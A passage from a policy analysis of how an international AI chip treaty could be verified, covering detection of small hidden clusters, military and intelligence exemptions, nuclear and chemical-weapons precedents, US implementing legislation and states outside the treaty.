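Satellites and electricity monitoring don't help find a cluster as small as 16 chips. The remaining methods depend on records and people, and a government can influence both. Mandatory reporting, for example, works well for finding honest owners but does not expose a ministry that tells its own laboratory not to report. The high rating of sales records as a way to find clusters in other states is hard to explain, because Scher and colleagues expect foreign inspectors to check only samples of the records, while a country's own authorities would see all of them. A sample would be very unlikely to include the sale of 16 particular chips.

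Whistleblowers could help most where a government controls the other evidence. Scher and colleagues expect many people to be willing to report hidden chips, since governments would sign such a treaty only if concern about AI were widespread. They also note that even a carefully divided secret project needs many workers. If each person involved independently had the same chance of reporting it in a year,

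chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − chance per person)^number of people

If each person working on a secret project had a 1% chance of exposing it in a given year, a project with 200 people would have an 87% chance of exposure that year, compared with 10% for a project with ten. Whistleblower programmes are therefore much more promising for large sites than for small ones. However, if the government chose loyal staff and the chance fell to 0.1% each, the larger project's risk would be only 18%. A report would also have to reach another government or the treaty body, which is why the Scher draft includes protected channels run by its technical body.

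### Is a 16-chip line workable?

Scher and colleagues think that a 16-chip threshold would be difficult but feasible, while Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection becomes much harder below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They disagree less about satellites than these numbers suggest, because Scher and colleagues, too, are confident in intelligence services only for sites of around 10,000. They are unsure about sites of 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

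Enforcing the 16-chip threshold depends on domestic policing. A government can order owners to report, demand records from distributors, question data-center technicians and send police to investigate smuggling. These powers could uncover a start-up with 50 unregistered chips, which a foreign satellite could not find. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. This omission matters much more if the government itself is cheating than if a private company is.

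Scher and colleagues acknowledge that collecting chips into declared sites may not provide enough assurance if a state sabotages its own search, so they would also rely on foreign intelligence and challenge inspections. Intelligence services may be much better at finding hidden clusters than public research suggests, since they can recruit insiders and intercept messages as well as study images. But nobody outside those services can judge how small a cluster they could find, so there is little public evidence either that they could find 1,000 chips or that they would miss 50,000.

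Scher also co-wrote *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which warns that a state could probably hide 5,000 chips at a time. The two positions are compatible if the 16-chip threshold is mainly a rule for governments to enforce against their own companies and citizens, and it is reasonable for that purpose. However, the public evidence does not show that rival governments could verify each other's compliance with it.

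### How large a hidden cluster would matter

The answer depends on the training limit. The table applies two training times to the limits in other proposals. One is the two-year standard that the 16-chip threshold is based on, and the other is a much faster 30-day run. Both again assume 8-bit training at half of peak speed.

| Training limit | Hidden H100s needed to reach it in two years | Hidden H100s needed to reach it in 30 days |
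|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (Scher and colleagues) | 16 | 390 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | 160 | 3,900 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP (*A Narrow Path* and Aguirre) | 16,000 | 390,000 |

To secretly exceed a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, a state would need a cluster so large that satellites would have a good chance of finding it, unless the state concealed it well or divided it among smaller sites. If the limit were 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP, a site drawing well under 10 MW could exceed it, even in a 30-day run. The size of the site needed will also shrink as training methods improve.

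If other states could reliably find sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents but nothing smaller, the lowest limit that met the two-year standard would be about 6×10²⁶ FLOP. That is slightly more compute than Grok 4's training used, and roughly 600 times the limit that Scher and colleagues consider safe. A government that wanted the lower limit would have to rely on sales records, insiders and secret intelligence to find the clusters that satellites missed.

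## Military and intelligence clusters

Governments will want to keep some clusters secret for reasons unrelated to breaking a training limit. Suppose an intelligence agency uses 5,000 H100s to search intercepted phone calls and radio signals. It runs already trained models on them and has never trained a general-purpose model. A treaty could exempt this cluster, list it with lighter checks, or treat it like any commercial data center.

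Under the same assumptions as before, the cluster could reach the Scher draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 56 hours. If the agency secretly diverted 1% of the cluster's capacity, it could complete a forbidden run in under eight months. The site would draw about 5 MW, so satellites might not find it. With a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, however, the whole cluster would need more than six years to complete a forbidden run.

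### Why a government would want an exemption

A register entry could damage an intelligence agency's work even without an inspection. The number of chips and the links between them would help a rival estimate how much traffic the agency can process, and the address would show where to attack. Under the Scher draft, the rival would receive the whole entry, because the technical body (CTB) passes everything to both the US and Chinese governments. Inspectors who saw the agency's work might also learn whose phones it had tapped.

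A treaty would gain little from covering a military or intelligence cluster that really does not train general models. A government that had to choose between the treaty and its signals intelligence would probably reject the treaty. Governments might therefore accept inspections of the much larger commercial sites only if these clusters were exempt. An exemption might not keep a cluster secret, though, since Scher and colleagues expect that even classified programmes bought their chips through suppliers whose records investigators could trace.

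The EU's AI Act already exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's AI convention excludes national defence and does not require parties to apply it to activities that protect their national security. Governments are used to such exemptions, but these are weak precedents for a register. Both the Act and the convention mainly protect people from harmful uses of AI, and that protection is still worth having if another country's army is exempt. But a training ban between rivals loses much of its value if either side can train in secret.

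### An exemption in practice

The United States already has a similar exemption from nuclear inspections. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission explains that the country does not have to accept them because it is a nuclear-armed state under the NPT. It volunteered to admit IAEA inspectors to civilian facilities, and both of its agreements with the agency contain a national security exclusion. Congress's findings in *22 USC 8101* describe the later agreement, the Additional Protocol, as completely voluntary for the United States.

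The US Department of Defense instruction *Application of the National Security Exclusion* (2019) defines the exclusion broadly. The exclusion covers sites of direct national security significance that the department owns or leases, or once did. It also covers other sites if inspecting them could expose a defence site nearby or one they work with. If officials lack the information to decide about a facility, they exclude it until they have that information. They can also withdraw a facility that the IAEA already inspects, for a fixed period or indefinitely.

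During a visit, officials first try managed access, letting inspectors in while hiding what is secret. They use the exclusion if managed access would not protect the site. The exclusion does not apply to American government property abroad, which the department leaves to agreements with host countries. A chip treaty would also have to settle how to treat such property, because Germany might be responsible for declaring a cluster at an American base there.

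The exclusion does little harm to the nuclear system because the NPT allows the United States to have nuclear weapons, so inspectors at an American power plant are not trying to prove that the country has none. But a training ban would bind the United States and China as much as any other state, so copying the exclusion would remove checks from the two states best able to break the ban.

### The case against an exemption

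The argument for treating the signals intelligence cluster like any other is that its chips could also train models and the government itself decides which sites are secret, so an exempt site could carry out forbidden training undetected.

An H100 can do both jobs, and switching may take only new software and some cables. Supporters of an exemption can reply that some military systems use specialised processors or slow links that make them poor at training. That is a good reason to exempt hardware with those limits, whoever owns it. The Scher draft already bases coverage on what hardware can do. Its definition of AI chips includes other hardware that could effectively be repurposed for AI, and its examples of covered clusters include every supercomputer.

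Nobody outside a government can easily disprove its claim that a building is used for intelligence work. One counterargument is that governments would mostly be honest, since a false claim could wreck the treaty if a rival's spies exposed it. But the American nuclear rules suggest that even honest officials can end up applying a secrecy label more widely. If the same rules applied to chips, officials could exclude a commercial data center because it stood beside a military base, or because they had not finished reviewing it.

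An exemption for military and intelligence clusters would make cheating much easier, although the usual objection is that a state willing to cheat would build a hidden site anyway and could probably hide 5,000 chips. To supply a hidden site, a government must obtain chips outside the official accounts and disguise the building, whereas an exempt site could receive chips legally and post guards without arousing suspicion. Scher and colleagues want to protect whistleblowers partly because foreign intelligence may be unable to see inside military facilities. But whistleblowing may be less likely at secret agencies, which choose their staff for discretion.

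An exemption would also weaken the search for hidden clusters elsewhere. If the accounts showed that 20,000 chips were missing, the government could say they were at exempt sites, and nobody could check.

These points make a strong case against full exemption under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but they don't show that every site needs the same inspections. Identical treatment could put Chinese inspectors permanently inside an American signals agency, and vice versa. Neither government is likely to accept that. Inspectors also only need to know whether the chips are training a forbidden model, not what the agency has intercepted.

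### Lighter checks in the Scher draft

Article VII, paragraph 5, of the draft allows different checks for different clusters. The CTB would consider how likely a cluster is to be used for AI and how sensitive it is for national security. Sensitive sites could have more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security during visits. Scher and colleagues included this option because they expect militaries and intelligence agencies to resist monitoring.

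The paragraph changes only how inspectors check what the chips are doing. The government would still have to list the signals cluster, including its location and any available serial numbers. The rule on switching chips off would still apply, so an agency that accepted lighter checks could later have to shut down its system because those checks were inadequate.

Both criteria favour lighter checks for a cluster that runs no AI, such as one that simulates the weather for a navy. They conflict for a defence laboratory that trains language models, because such a site is both sensitive and likely to break the limit. The draft does not specify which criterion matters more, or who decides whether a site is sensitive. The United States and China could each use their veto over the CTB to keep intrusive methods out of their own sites, while other parties could not. Scher and colleagues acknowledge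 that different rules for different sites could damage the agreement if states thought the rules were unfair.

Counting the chips would be the easy part of inspecting the signals cluster. Of its 5,000 chips, 390 would be enough to complete a forbidden run elsewhere in 30 days. If that many were missing, inspectors who checked about 30 serial numbers would have a 90% chance of noticing, by the earlier sampling formula. The agency could switch off its screens during the visit.

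Checking what the chips had been doing would be much harder. Rerunning the work would expose the intercepts. The CTB could limit the speed of the links between chips, which would hinder ordinary training, but methods for training over slow connections would still work, and signals analysis might itself need fast links. A power detector like the one Kimpson tested could learn the cluster's normal pattern of power use without access to any intercepts, provided the agency trained no models during the recording.

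### Secret sites under the chemical weapons ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model than the American nuclear exclusion because its ban covers every party's armed forces, and inspectors can demand to see a military base. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* lets the host use managed access to protect national security, but not to hide a breach. The host can cover equipment, remove papers, limit chemical tests to checking whether listed substances are present, and in exceptional cases admit only individual inspectors to part of the site. To show that what it has hidden doesn't break the ban, the host might lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway.

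The host can also ask inspectors to choose some of its buildings at random instead of entering them all. Inspectors would often miss a single hidden cluster this way. If they could enter five of the 20 buildings on a base, they would have a 25% chance of choosing the one that holds the cluster.

The restricted chemical test is a more promising idea to adapt for chips, because it shows whether a listed substance is present and reveals little else about the plant. Inspectors at the signals cluster would need an instrument that could show whether the chips had trained a model while revealing equally little about their other work. The 2026 prototypes are a step towards one, but they are not yet dependable enough to replace access to the site.

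### Nuclear fuel for submarines

Countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons may still use nuclear material to power submarines. Article 14 of the IAEA's standard agreement lets them take this material out of ordinary inspection if they promise not to use it in weapons and keep the agency informed of its total quantity and composition. The agency does not have to approve the military activity or receive classified information about it. Ordinary inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use.

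Under a similar rule for chips, the government would tell the treaty body that 5,000 chips were in secret use without saying where. The official accounts would still balance, which is a clear improvement on full exemption. But while inspectors can measure returned nuclear fuel to see whether any is missing, a government could train a forbidden model on the chips and return them unchanged.

Australia and South Korea are still working out how to apply Article 14. Australia plans to acquire eight nuclear-powered submarines through AUKUS, its partnership with the United Kingdom and the United States, and was still consulting with the IAEA in June 2026 (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, *Agenda item 11*, 2026). South Korea notified the IAEA in September that it wanted to begin its own consultations (The Korea Times, *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards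 arrangement*, 2026).

China has objected to how the AUKUS partners are handling this. An IAEA circular describes a workshop, "AUKUS: New Challenges to the IAEA Safeguards", that China's mission in Vienna held in April 2025, and an effort to start intergovernmental discussions on the programme. In *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners*, Kitsell (2025) told critics that the agency has the authority to negotiate such arrangements directly and in confidence with individual states. Kitsell added that the agency would still verify throughout the submarines' life that Australia had not diverted any material.

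A chip treaty would probably cause the same dispute. The state with the secret site would want to settle the terms privately with the inspectors, and its rivals would want to know what the inspectors had agreed to. The Scher draft rules out private terms between the United States and the CTB, because it requires the CTB to share everything with China.

### How much computing the armed forces have

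Neither the American nor the Chinese government publishes a total for its military and intelligence AI computing, but some large American systems are publicly known. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, simulates nuclear weapons. It has about 44,000 AMD processors, each roughly as fast as an H100 at 16-bit arithmetic. It could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about six and a half hours, so the Scher draft would cover it even though it is not mainly used for AI.

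In November 2025, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for the US government, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity across its top-secret, secret and other government cloud regions. At about 1 MW per 1,000 H100s, that could power about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for 260 of the signals clusters. Civilian agencies would use some of the capacity, so the total is not an estimate of military computing.

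No comparable figures are public for China's armed forces. China's Tianhe supercomputers show why outsiders would struggle to estimate them. A military university developed the machines, but they stood in national computing centers that also served civilian researchers. In 2015, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to the university and three of the centers because it believed the machines contributed to work on nuclear explosives. Estimates of how many AI chips China has bought or made do not show how many its armed forces can use.

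### Data centers that serve both companies and armies

Armed forces also rent computing from companies. In December 2022, the US Department of Defense chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion in total. Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s in one building and an army rents 2,000 of them for secret work. Which chips a military exemption covered would depend on whether it applied to the owner, the building, the customer or the job.

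| What the treaty exempts | Chips exempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chips the army owns | None | Inspectors can check the secret work |
| Buildings where secret work takes place | 100,000 | Commercial training escapes inspection too |
| Chips rented for secret work | 2,000 | Enough for five forbidden runs a month |
| Secret jobs | Changes from hour to hour | Inspectors must trust the operator's schedule |

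The American nuclear rules would tend to exempt the whole building, since inspecting the commercial chips might expose the secret work. They also cover national security programmes that DoD only funds. In July 2025, DoD awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Under a similar rule for chips, the government could try to exempt some clusters that belong to or serve the leading AI developers, the clusters it is most important for a training limit to cover.

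Separating military from commercial computing would solve much of this problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes keeping AI data centers away from sensitive military facilities, because inspections there could leak secrets. Militaries could likewise move their secret work out of commercial buildings. They could no longer easily borrow spare commercial chips in a crisis, and an enemy could more easily identify a purely military data center. But companies could no longer use a military customer as a reason to keep inspectors out.

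### A limited allowance for secret chips

Negotiators could also let each state keep a fixed number of chips in secret clusters. The state would report the total, as countries do with submarine fuel, and open all its other clusters to inspection. The limit would have to apply to the combined total across all secret sites, because a government could move the chips into one building or connect them.

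The size of this allowance would depend on the training limit. If the allowance were set so that the secret chips would need at least two years to reach the limit, following the Scher draft's reasoning for small clusters, each state could have about 16,000 H100-equivalents under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. The signals cluster would fit, but El Capitan would not, since it could reach that limit in about nine months. The United States could list El Capitan without revealing much, because its location is already public, but it would still have to accept some check on its use.

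Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the allowance for unmonitored hardware would be 16 chips, far too few for an intelligence agency. A government that wanted the lower limit would have to accept some monitoring of its secret clusters or let its rivals keep theirs unmonitored too.

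## National laws that would make private owners report

Governments would sign a chip treaty, but companies own most of the chips, and universities, smaller firms and a few individuals also own clusters. The treaty would oblige the US government to declare all of these clusters. Unless Congress had passed a law requiring owners to report, however, an owner who refused to describe a cluster would probably not be breaking American law.

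Scher and colleagues expect governments to use both existing and new legal powers. They acknowledge that an authoritarian government could abuse the power to track AI infrastructure. As safeguards, they suggest defining the power narrowly, making its use transparent and sharing control between countries.

### What the law would have to contain

Lawyers call a national law that carries out a treaty implementing legislation. For a chip register, it would need at least these parts:

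| Provision | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Duty to report | Make owners or operators describe their clusters and keep records |
| National authority | Name the office that collects reports and deals with the treaty body |
| Powers of entry | Get inspectors into private buildings, with a warrant if necessary |
| Confidentiality | Keep trade secrets from competitors |
| Penalties | Make hiding a cluster more costly than declaring it |
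| Compensation | Pay owners who lose property or secrets |
| Control of resale | Stop owners from selling chips without approval |

A government would also need to pass its law and start collecting reports before the treaty took effect, because the Scher draft gives states 120 days to submit a register. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997, but the US Commerce Department did not publish its rules for industry until 30 December 1999, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2006).

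### From the operator to the treaty body

The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, carried out through rules from 1999, is the closest American precedent for a chip law. Anyone in the United States who makes, processes, uses, imports or exports a chemical covered by the convention must keep records and report to the government. The Act defines a person to include companies, public institutions and states, so a chip law with the same definition would cover state universities.

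The U.S. State Department is the national authority and deals with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security collects reports from private plants and escorts the inspectors. Officials may ask only for the minimum information the OPCW needs and should avoid duplicating reports required by other laws.

Under a similar chip law, the operator of the fictional Northmoor data center would send the Commerce Department a list of its chips. Commerce would compare the list with the manufacturer's sales records and ask about any difference. The State Department would then send the combined national register to the CTB, which would share it with China.

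The law would have to specify who reports when several companies are involved. A bank might own Northmoor's chips, a cloud company might run them and an AI developer might rent them. The cloud company is best placed to count the chips, while the developer knows what it is training. A short report from the bank would give Commerce a second count to check against the cloud company's.

Owners would also have to report to Commerce early enough for the government to meet the treaty's deadlines. If an owner could wait until the end of the quarter to report a sale, the government could not give the CTB the 14 days' notice that the draft requires for moving chips. The law would need a separate, earlier deadline for transfers.

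### Consent and warrants

When the OPCW announces a routine inspection, the State Department must notify the plant within six hours, or as soon as possible after that. The plant then has four hours to consent, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 716*. Its owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason" under the 1998 Act, but Commerce will then seek a warrant. Wilfully obstructing an authorised inspection is an offence, so the owner presumably can no longer refuse once a judge has issued the warrant.

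U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* contains a second model. The United States Additional Protocol Implementation Act of 2006 covers "complementary access", the wider visits that the IAEA can request under its protocol with the United States. The two laws set different tests for a warrant:

| Visit | Warrant if the owner refuses | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
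| Routine chemical inspection | Administrative | The plant has to report, and inspectors chose it by the agreed procedure |
| Chemical challenge inspection | Criminal | Probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law |
| IAEA complementary access | Administrative | Probable cause to believe that reports are wrong or incomplete, or a neutral plan for choosing sites |

These tests matter most for undeclared buildings. Suppose China asked to inspect the Ohio warehouse and the owner refused. Under the chemical rule, American officials would have to persuade a judge they had probable cause, perhaps using evidence that China wanted to keep secret. Under the Act, the notice to the owner must also include "all appropriate evidence or reasons" that the accusing state has provided. If the evidence came from an employee, the notice could help the owner identify the informant.

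If a chip law copied the routine timings, ten of the Scher draft's 24 hours could pass before officials asked for a warrant. They would then have 14 hours to get the warrant from a judge and bring the inspectors to the site.

The nuclear law is better suited to random searches. For example, a treaty could select buildings by lottery from all those with a grid connection above 1 MW, and officials could present the lottery to a judge as a neutral plan. But this would not justify letting each power pick a few buildings without giving a reason, because a rival government's unexplained choice is neither neutral nor evidence of a breach.

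The need for warrants comes from the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses entry, but that a neutral inspection plan can justify the warrant. The Court allows some warrantless inspections of closely regulated industries. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it counted only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards.

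Data centers are not on that list, so Congress could not safely assume that inspectors may enter them without a warrant. The nuclear law allows entry without consent or a warrant when the protocol requires access within two hours, but only as far as the Fourth Amendment permits. A chip law could include the same clause, but it would leave courts to decide whether the Fourth Amendment permits such entry to data centers.

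### Short visits and permanent inspectors

Both laws provide for visits, whereas the Scher draft calls for continuous checks and might put resident inspectors in data centers. Commerce's chemical rules limit most types of plant to two routine inspections a year, each lasting 24 or 96 hours. The convention allows monitoring instruments at plants that handle the most dangerous chemicals, but Commerce does not expect to use them at private plants.

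Congress could instead require a licence to operate a large data center and make continuous monitoring a condition of the licence. Nuclear power is regulated in a similar way, with inspectors working on site. But the 1998 Act forbids the government from requiring anyone to waive a constitutional right in return for a contract or benefit. If Congress copied that clause, owners might argue that it ruled out the monitoring condition.

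A chip law would also have to let inspectors see records that the 1998 Act normally protects. Chemical inspectors may not examine research, pricing or personnel data unless the convention requires it. Checking a training run under the Scher draft would mean reading the developer's code, which is the kind of research data that companies most want to protect.

### Trade secrets and compensation

The 1998 Act exempts companies' confidential information from public records requests. An official or OPCW staff member who leaks it can go to prison for up to five years. An FBI agent accompanies each inspection team, but employees of the environmental and workplace safety agencies may not. This should reassure owners who fear that an arms inspection will turn into a pollution inspection, though the Commerce Department can still share what it learns with other agencies to enforce any other law. AI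 developers might want a stricter rule if inspectors could see copyrighted material in their training data.

If an inspector steals a trade secret, the company can sue the US government for compensation. It must first give a year's notice, during which the State Department seeks redress through diplomacy. In court, the company has to present initial evidence that someone took or disclosed the secret without permission, and the government then has to disprove the claim. The government cannot plead sovereign immunity, which usually protects governments from lawsuits.

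These rules are generous to owners but could be expensive if the secret were a leading developer's training method. The Act also lets the United States impose sanctions on inspectors, foreign companies and governments responsible for a theft. Under a chip treaty, sanctions on the Chinese government would be a poor remedy because they could drive away China, whose cooperation the treaty most needs.

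### Would moving a small cluster be a taking?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. Making the owner of a few servers move them into a monitored facility, as the Scher draft may require, would raise the question of whether the government had taken them.

The owner would have an arguable claim for compensation. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government must pay when it takes physical possession of goods, just as it must for land. The government could answer that the server owner keeps title and use, while the raisin growers in *Horne* had to give up part of their crop. A rule requiring permission to sell chips looks easier to defend. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Court upheld a ban on selling eagle feathers that people already owned, partly because the owners could still keep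 the feathers.

Congress could avoid most of this uncertainty by paying for the move or offering to buy the chips. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, a cluster of 24 would cost about $750,000. If there were 1,000 such clusters, the government could buy them all for about $750 million. Owners of large data centers might lose much more, because a training ban would make their chips less valuable. But American courts rarely award compensation for a rule that only lowers the value of property.

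To enforce rules on reselling chips, Congress would have to create a power over domestic sales. Importers of the most dangerous chemicals must notify the Commerce Department 45 days in advance and may buy only from a state that has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 719*. That rule rests on a separate law about international economic emergencies, which would be little help when one American company sold used chips to another.

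### Penalties that large owners would notice

The Commerce Department investigates violations of the 1998 Act, and the State Department imposes the fines, after a hearing if the accused asks for one. In August 2026, the maximum civil fines were $48,119 for obstructing an inspection and $9,624 for failing to report or keep records, according to the eCFR's *Subpart C—Recordkeeping and Inspection Requirements*. Each day of obstruction is a separate violation. Anyone who knowingly violates the Act can also be sentenced to up to a year in prison.

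Relative to the price of their chips, these fines would be much heavier for small owners than for large ones. An owner of 24 H100s who kept inspectors out for 16 days could owe more than the chips had cost. A company with 10,000 H100s that kept inspectors out for a whole year would owe at most $17.6 million, less than 6% of the price of its chips. The fine for failing to report is even lower, at less than a third of the price of one H100.

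Prison and court orders would deter large companies more than these fines, but a chip law could also base penalties on the value of the cluster. American law already lets the government confiscate property used to make or possess chemical weapons. If it could also confiscate chips that an owner had deliberately hidden, owners of larger clusters would lose more. Honest mistakes in a report could still lead to small fines.

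### How far existing law goes

The United States came closest to a domestic register in 2024. Executive Order 14110 had required the Commerce Department to make anyone with a large cluster report its existence, location and total computing power. The department's proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) called for quarterly reports that would also cover plans for the following six months. The proposal kept the order's very high size threshold, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024).

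Commerce had not finalised the rule as of November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, which removed the instruction that had prompted the proposal.

Commerce had also relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand reports and inspect premises to assess the industries that support national defence. A later president could use this power without a new law if the Act was still in force. But Commerce had promised to keep companies' reports confidential under the Act, so the Act would be a weak basis for sending them to China.

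More recent American measures have other aims. A bill introduced by Representatives Nanette Barragán and Don Beyer would make AI data centers above 50 MW report their environmental footprint every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Another bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). In November 2026, the Commerce Department restricted chip sales to some data centers abroad, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. That rule could help trace exports, but neither it nor California's law on frontier developers makes American owners list the chips they keep.

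Since 2024, the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive has required data centers with at least 500 kW of computing equipment to report their owner, location and energy use, unless they are used only for defence. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model's training passing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of knowing that it will. Neither law requires a list of chips.

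In China, companies must file details of most private investment projects with the authorities, including their location and scale, under State Council rules in force since 2017. Rules that took effect in 2023 also require an energy review before construction if a project will use 5 million kilowatt-hours or more a year. Local officials should therefore have records of most purpose-built data centers, though an owner could later change the chips inside.

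The table converts these thresholds at the earlier rate of about 1 MW per 1,000 H100s.

| Rule | Smallest site covered | What officials would learn | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal of 2024 | About 101,000 H100s | Location and computing power | Not finalised, and the order behind it revoked |
| Barragán and Beyer's bill | About 50,000 H100s | Environmental footprint | Bill |
| EU energy reporting | About 500 H100s | Owner, location and energy use | In force since 2024 |
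| Chinese energy review | About 570 H100s | Planned energy use | In force since 2023 |

A government could use the European and Chinese records to check whether chip owners had failed to declare a building. Those records would not be enough for the Scher draft, because a site with 500 H100s could complete a forbidden training run in 23 days, and smaller sites would not appear in them.

### The burden on universities and small firms

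A threshold of 16 chips would cover owners who have never dealt with an arms treaty, but according to the September draft's notes on the website If Anyone Builds It, very few individuals own that many H100s.

This is a good answer for hobbyists but hardly covers organisations. A university department can spend $500,000 from a research grant, and a start-up can raise that much from investors. Scher and colleagues do not say how many universities and small firms own clusters above the threshold, so nobody can estimate the total burden from their reply.

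Reporting need not be hard for these owners. A department with three servers would list 24 chips and update the list when something changed. Moving the servers and getting permission for each repair would be a much greater burden. The chemical rules reduce a similar burden by setting the inspection threshold for one group of chemicals at ten times the declaration threshold. If a chip law did the same, owners would report clusters above 16 H100s but admit inspectors only above 160. But 160 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 73 days, so this concession would seriously weaken the Scher draft's ban. The same cluster would need 200 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, if the limit were set there instead.

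A government that wanted the lower limit could pay small owners' costs instead. Under the 1998 Act, the Defense Department can help private plants prepare for inspections, free of charge for small businesses. Inspected plants must also report their costs to Commerce within 90 days, and the president reports the total to Congress. Similar reports on chip inspections would soon show whether the burden was as heavy as critics expected.

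The number of small owners will also grow as hardware gets cheaper. If the CTB lowered the threshold in an emergency, someone with two eight-chip servers might have to report them. Commerce would need the power to adopt such a change quickly, but the law should give owners who are newly covered notice and time to report before any penalty applies.

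## Clusters in states that stay outside the treaty

A national reporting law helps only in states that have joined the treaty. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent. If Brazil stayed out of a chip treaty, it would have no duty to declare its clusters, admit inspectors or respect the training limit.

States outside the treaty would matter even if the United States and China both joined. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if those two countries halted AI development and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next-closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

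The parties' options for dealing with a cluster depend on their connection to it. A non-party may own its chips, or it may rent computing inside a party's territory. A company from a party state may run a data center in a non-party state. A state may also join the treaty, build up its clusters and then withdraw.

The UN Security Council offers one way to bind states that refuse to join the treaty, because all UN members have agreed in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. In 2004, the Council required every state to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. The United States and China could propose a similar resolution on chip clusters, but Russia, France or the United Kingdom could veto it.

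### How much computing is in other countries

Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, which leaves about 18% for everyone else. Of the world total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, that is about 3.6 million. A non-party with 1% of that 3.6 million could reach the Scher draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about eight hours and 10²⁷ FLOP in almost 11 months.

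Other estimates give the rest of the world a slightly smaller share. The last row of the table comes from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*.

| Estimate | United States | China | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips by destination since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 72% | About 10% | About 18% |
| Performance of known clusters, May 2025 (Epoch AI) | About 75% | 15% | About 10% |
| Projected ownership in 2031 (Europe 2031) | About 69% | About 15% | About 16% |

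The second row is least reliable for China. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's cluster data, treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because outsiders can verify few of the country's systems.

Even if their share of the world's chips stayed the same, other countries would have far more chips each year. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the 3.6 million H100-equivalents outside the two powers would become about 12 million in a year. *Europe 2031* projects 21 gigawatts of capacity for Europe alone by 2031. At today's efficiency, that would power about as many H100-equivalents as the world has now.

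### Denying chips to a non-party

Under Article I of the Scher draft, only parties may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. The parties can't legally bind non-parties to this rule, so they would try to enforce it by refusing to sell to them. The draft presumes that the technical body, the CTB, will reject any sale of AI chips or chip-making equipment to a non-party.

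The draft also restricts ordinary electronics. Parties would need the CTB's permission to sell a non-party any other chip made with a 28-nanometer or more advanced process, including the main processors in phones and laptops, or the equipment to make such chips. This would give the parties a great deal of leverage, but it could leave hospitals and car factories short of parts in a country that had never tried to train a large model. The CTB could prevent such shortages by giving standing permission for common products.

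A country that joined the treaty could buy AI chips and use them under supervision. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* presents the ability to make and own chips "without a protective response from other states" as an incentive to join, so part of the incentive is that other countries would not attack the chips.

The parties would also watch non-parties, but the draft only encourages them to help each other do so. Non-parties could hide their clusters from other states' satellites, which parties promise not to do. Employees might still report a secret project, because the draft's whistleblower protections, including asylum, cover any activity that poses a serious risk of human extinction. If the parties found such a project, they could impose sanctions, freeze assets or refuse visas.

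### Whether export controls have held

American export controls on China are the best recent test of denying a country AI chips. They have worked poorly for finished chips, since smuggling may have supplied about a third of China's computing capacity. They have worked better at limiting China's ability to make its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% as much by 2028 if it can't obtain foreign memory.

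This suggests that denial could keep most non-parties from building a modern chip industry but not from collecting a few thousand chips. That many chips would be little threat under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, but 5,000 H100s could break a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 56 hours.

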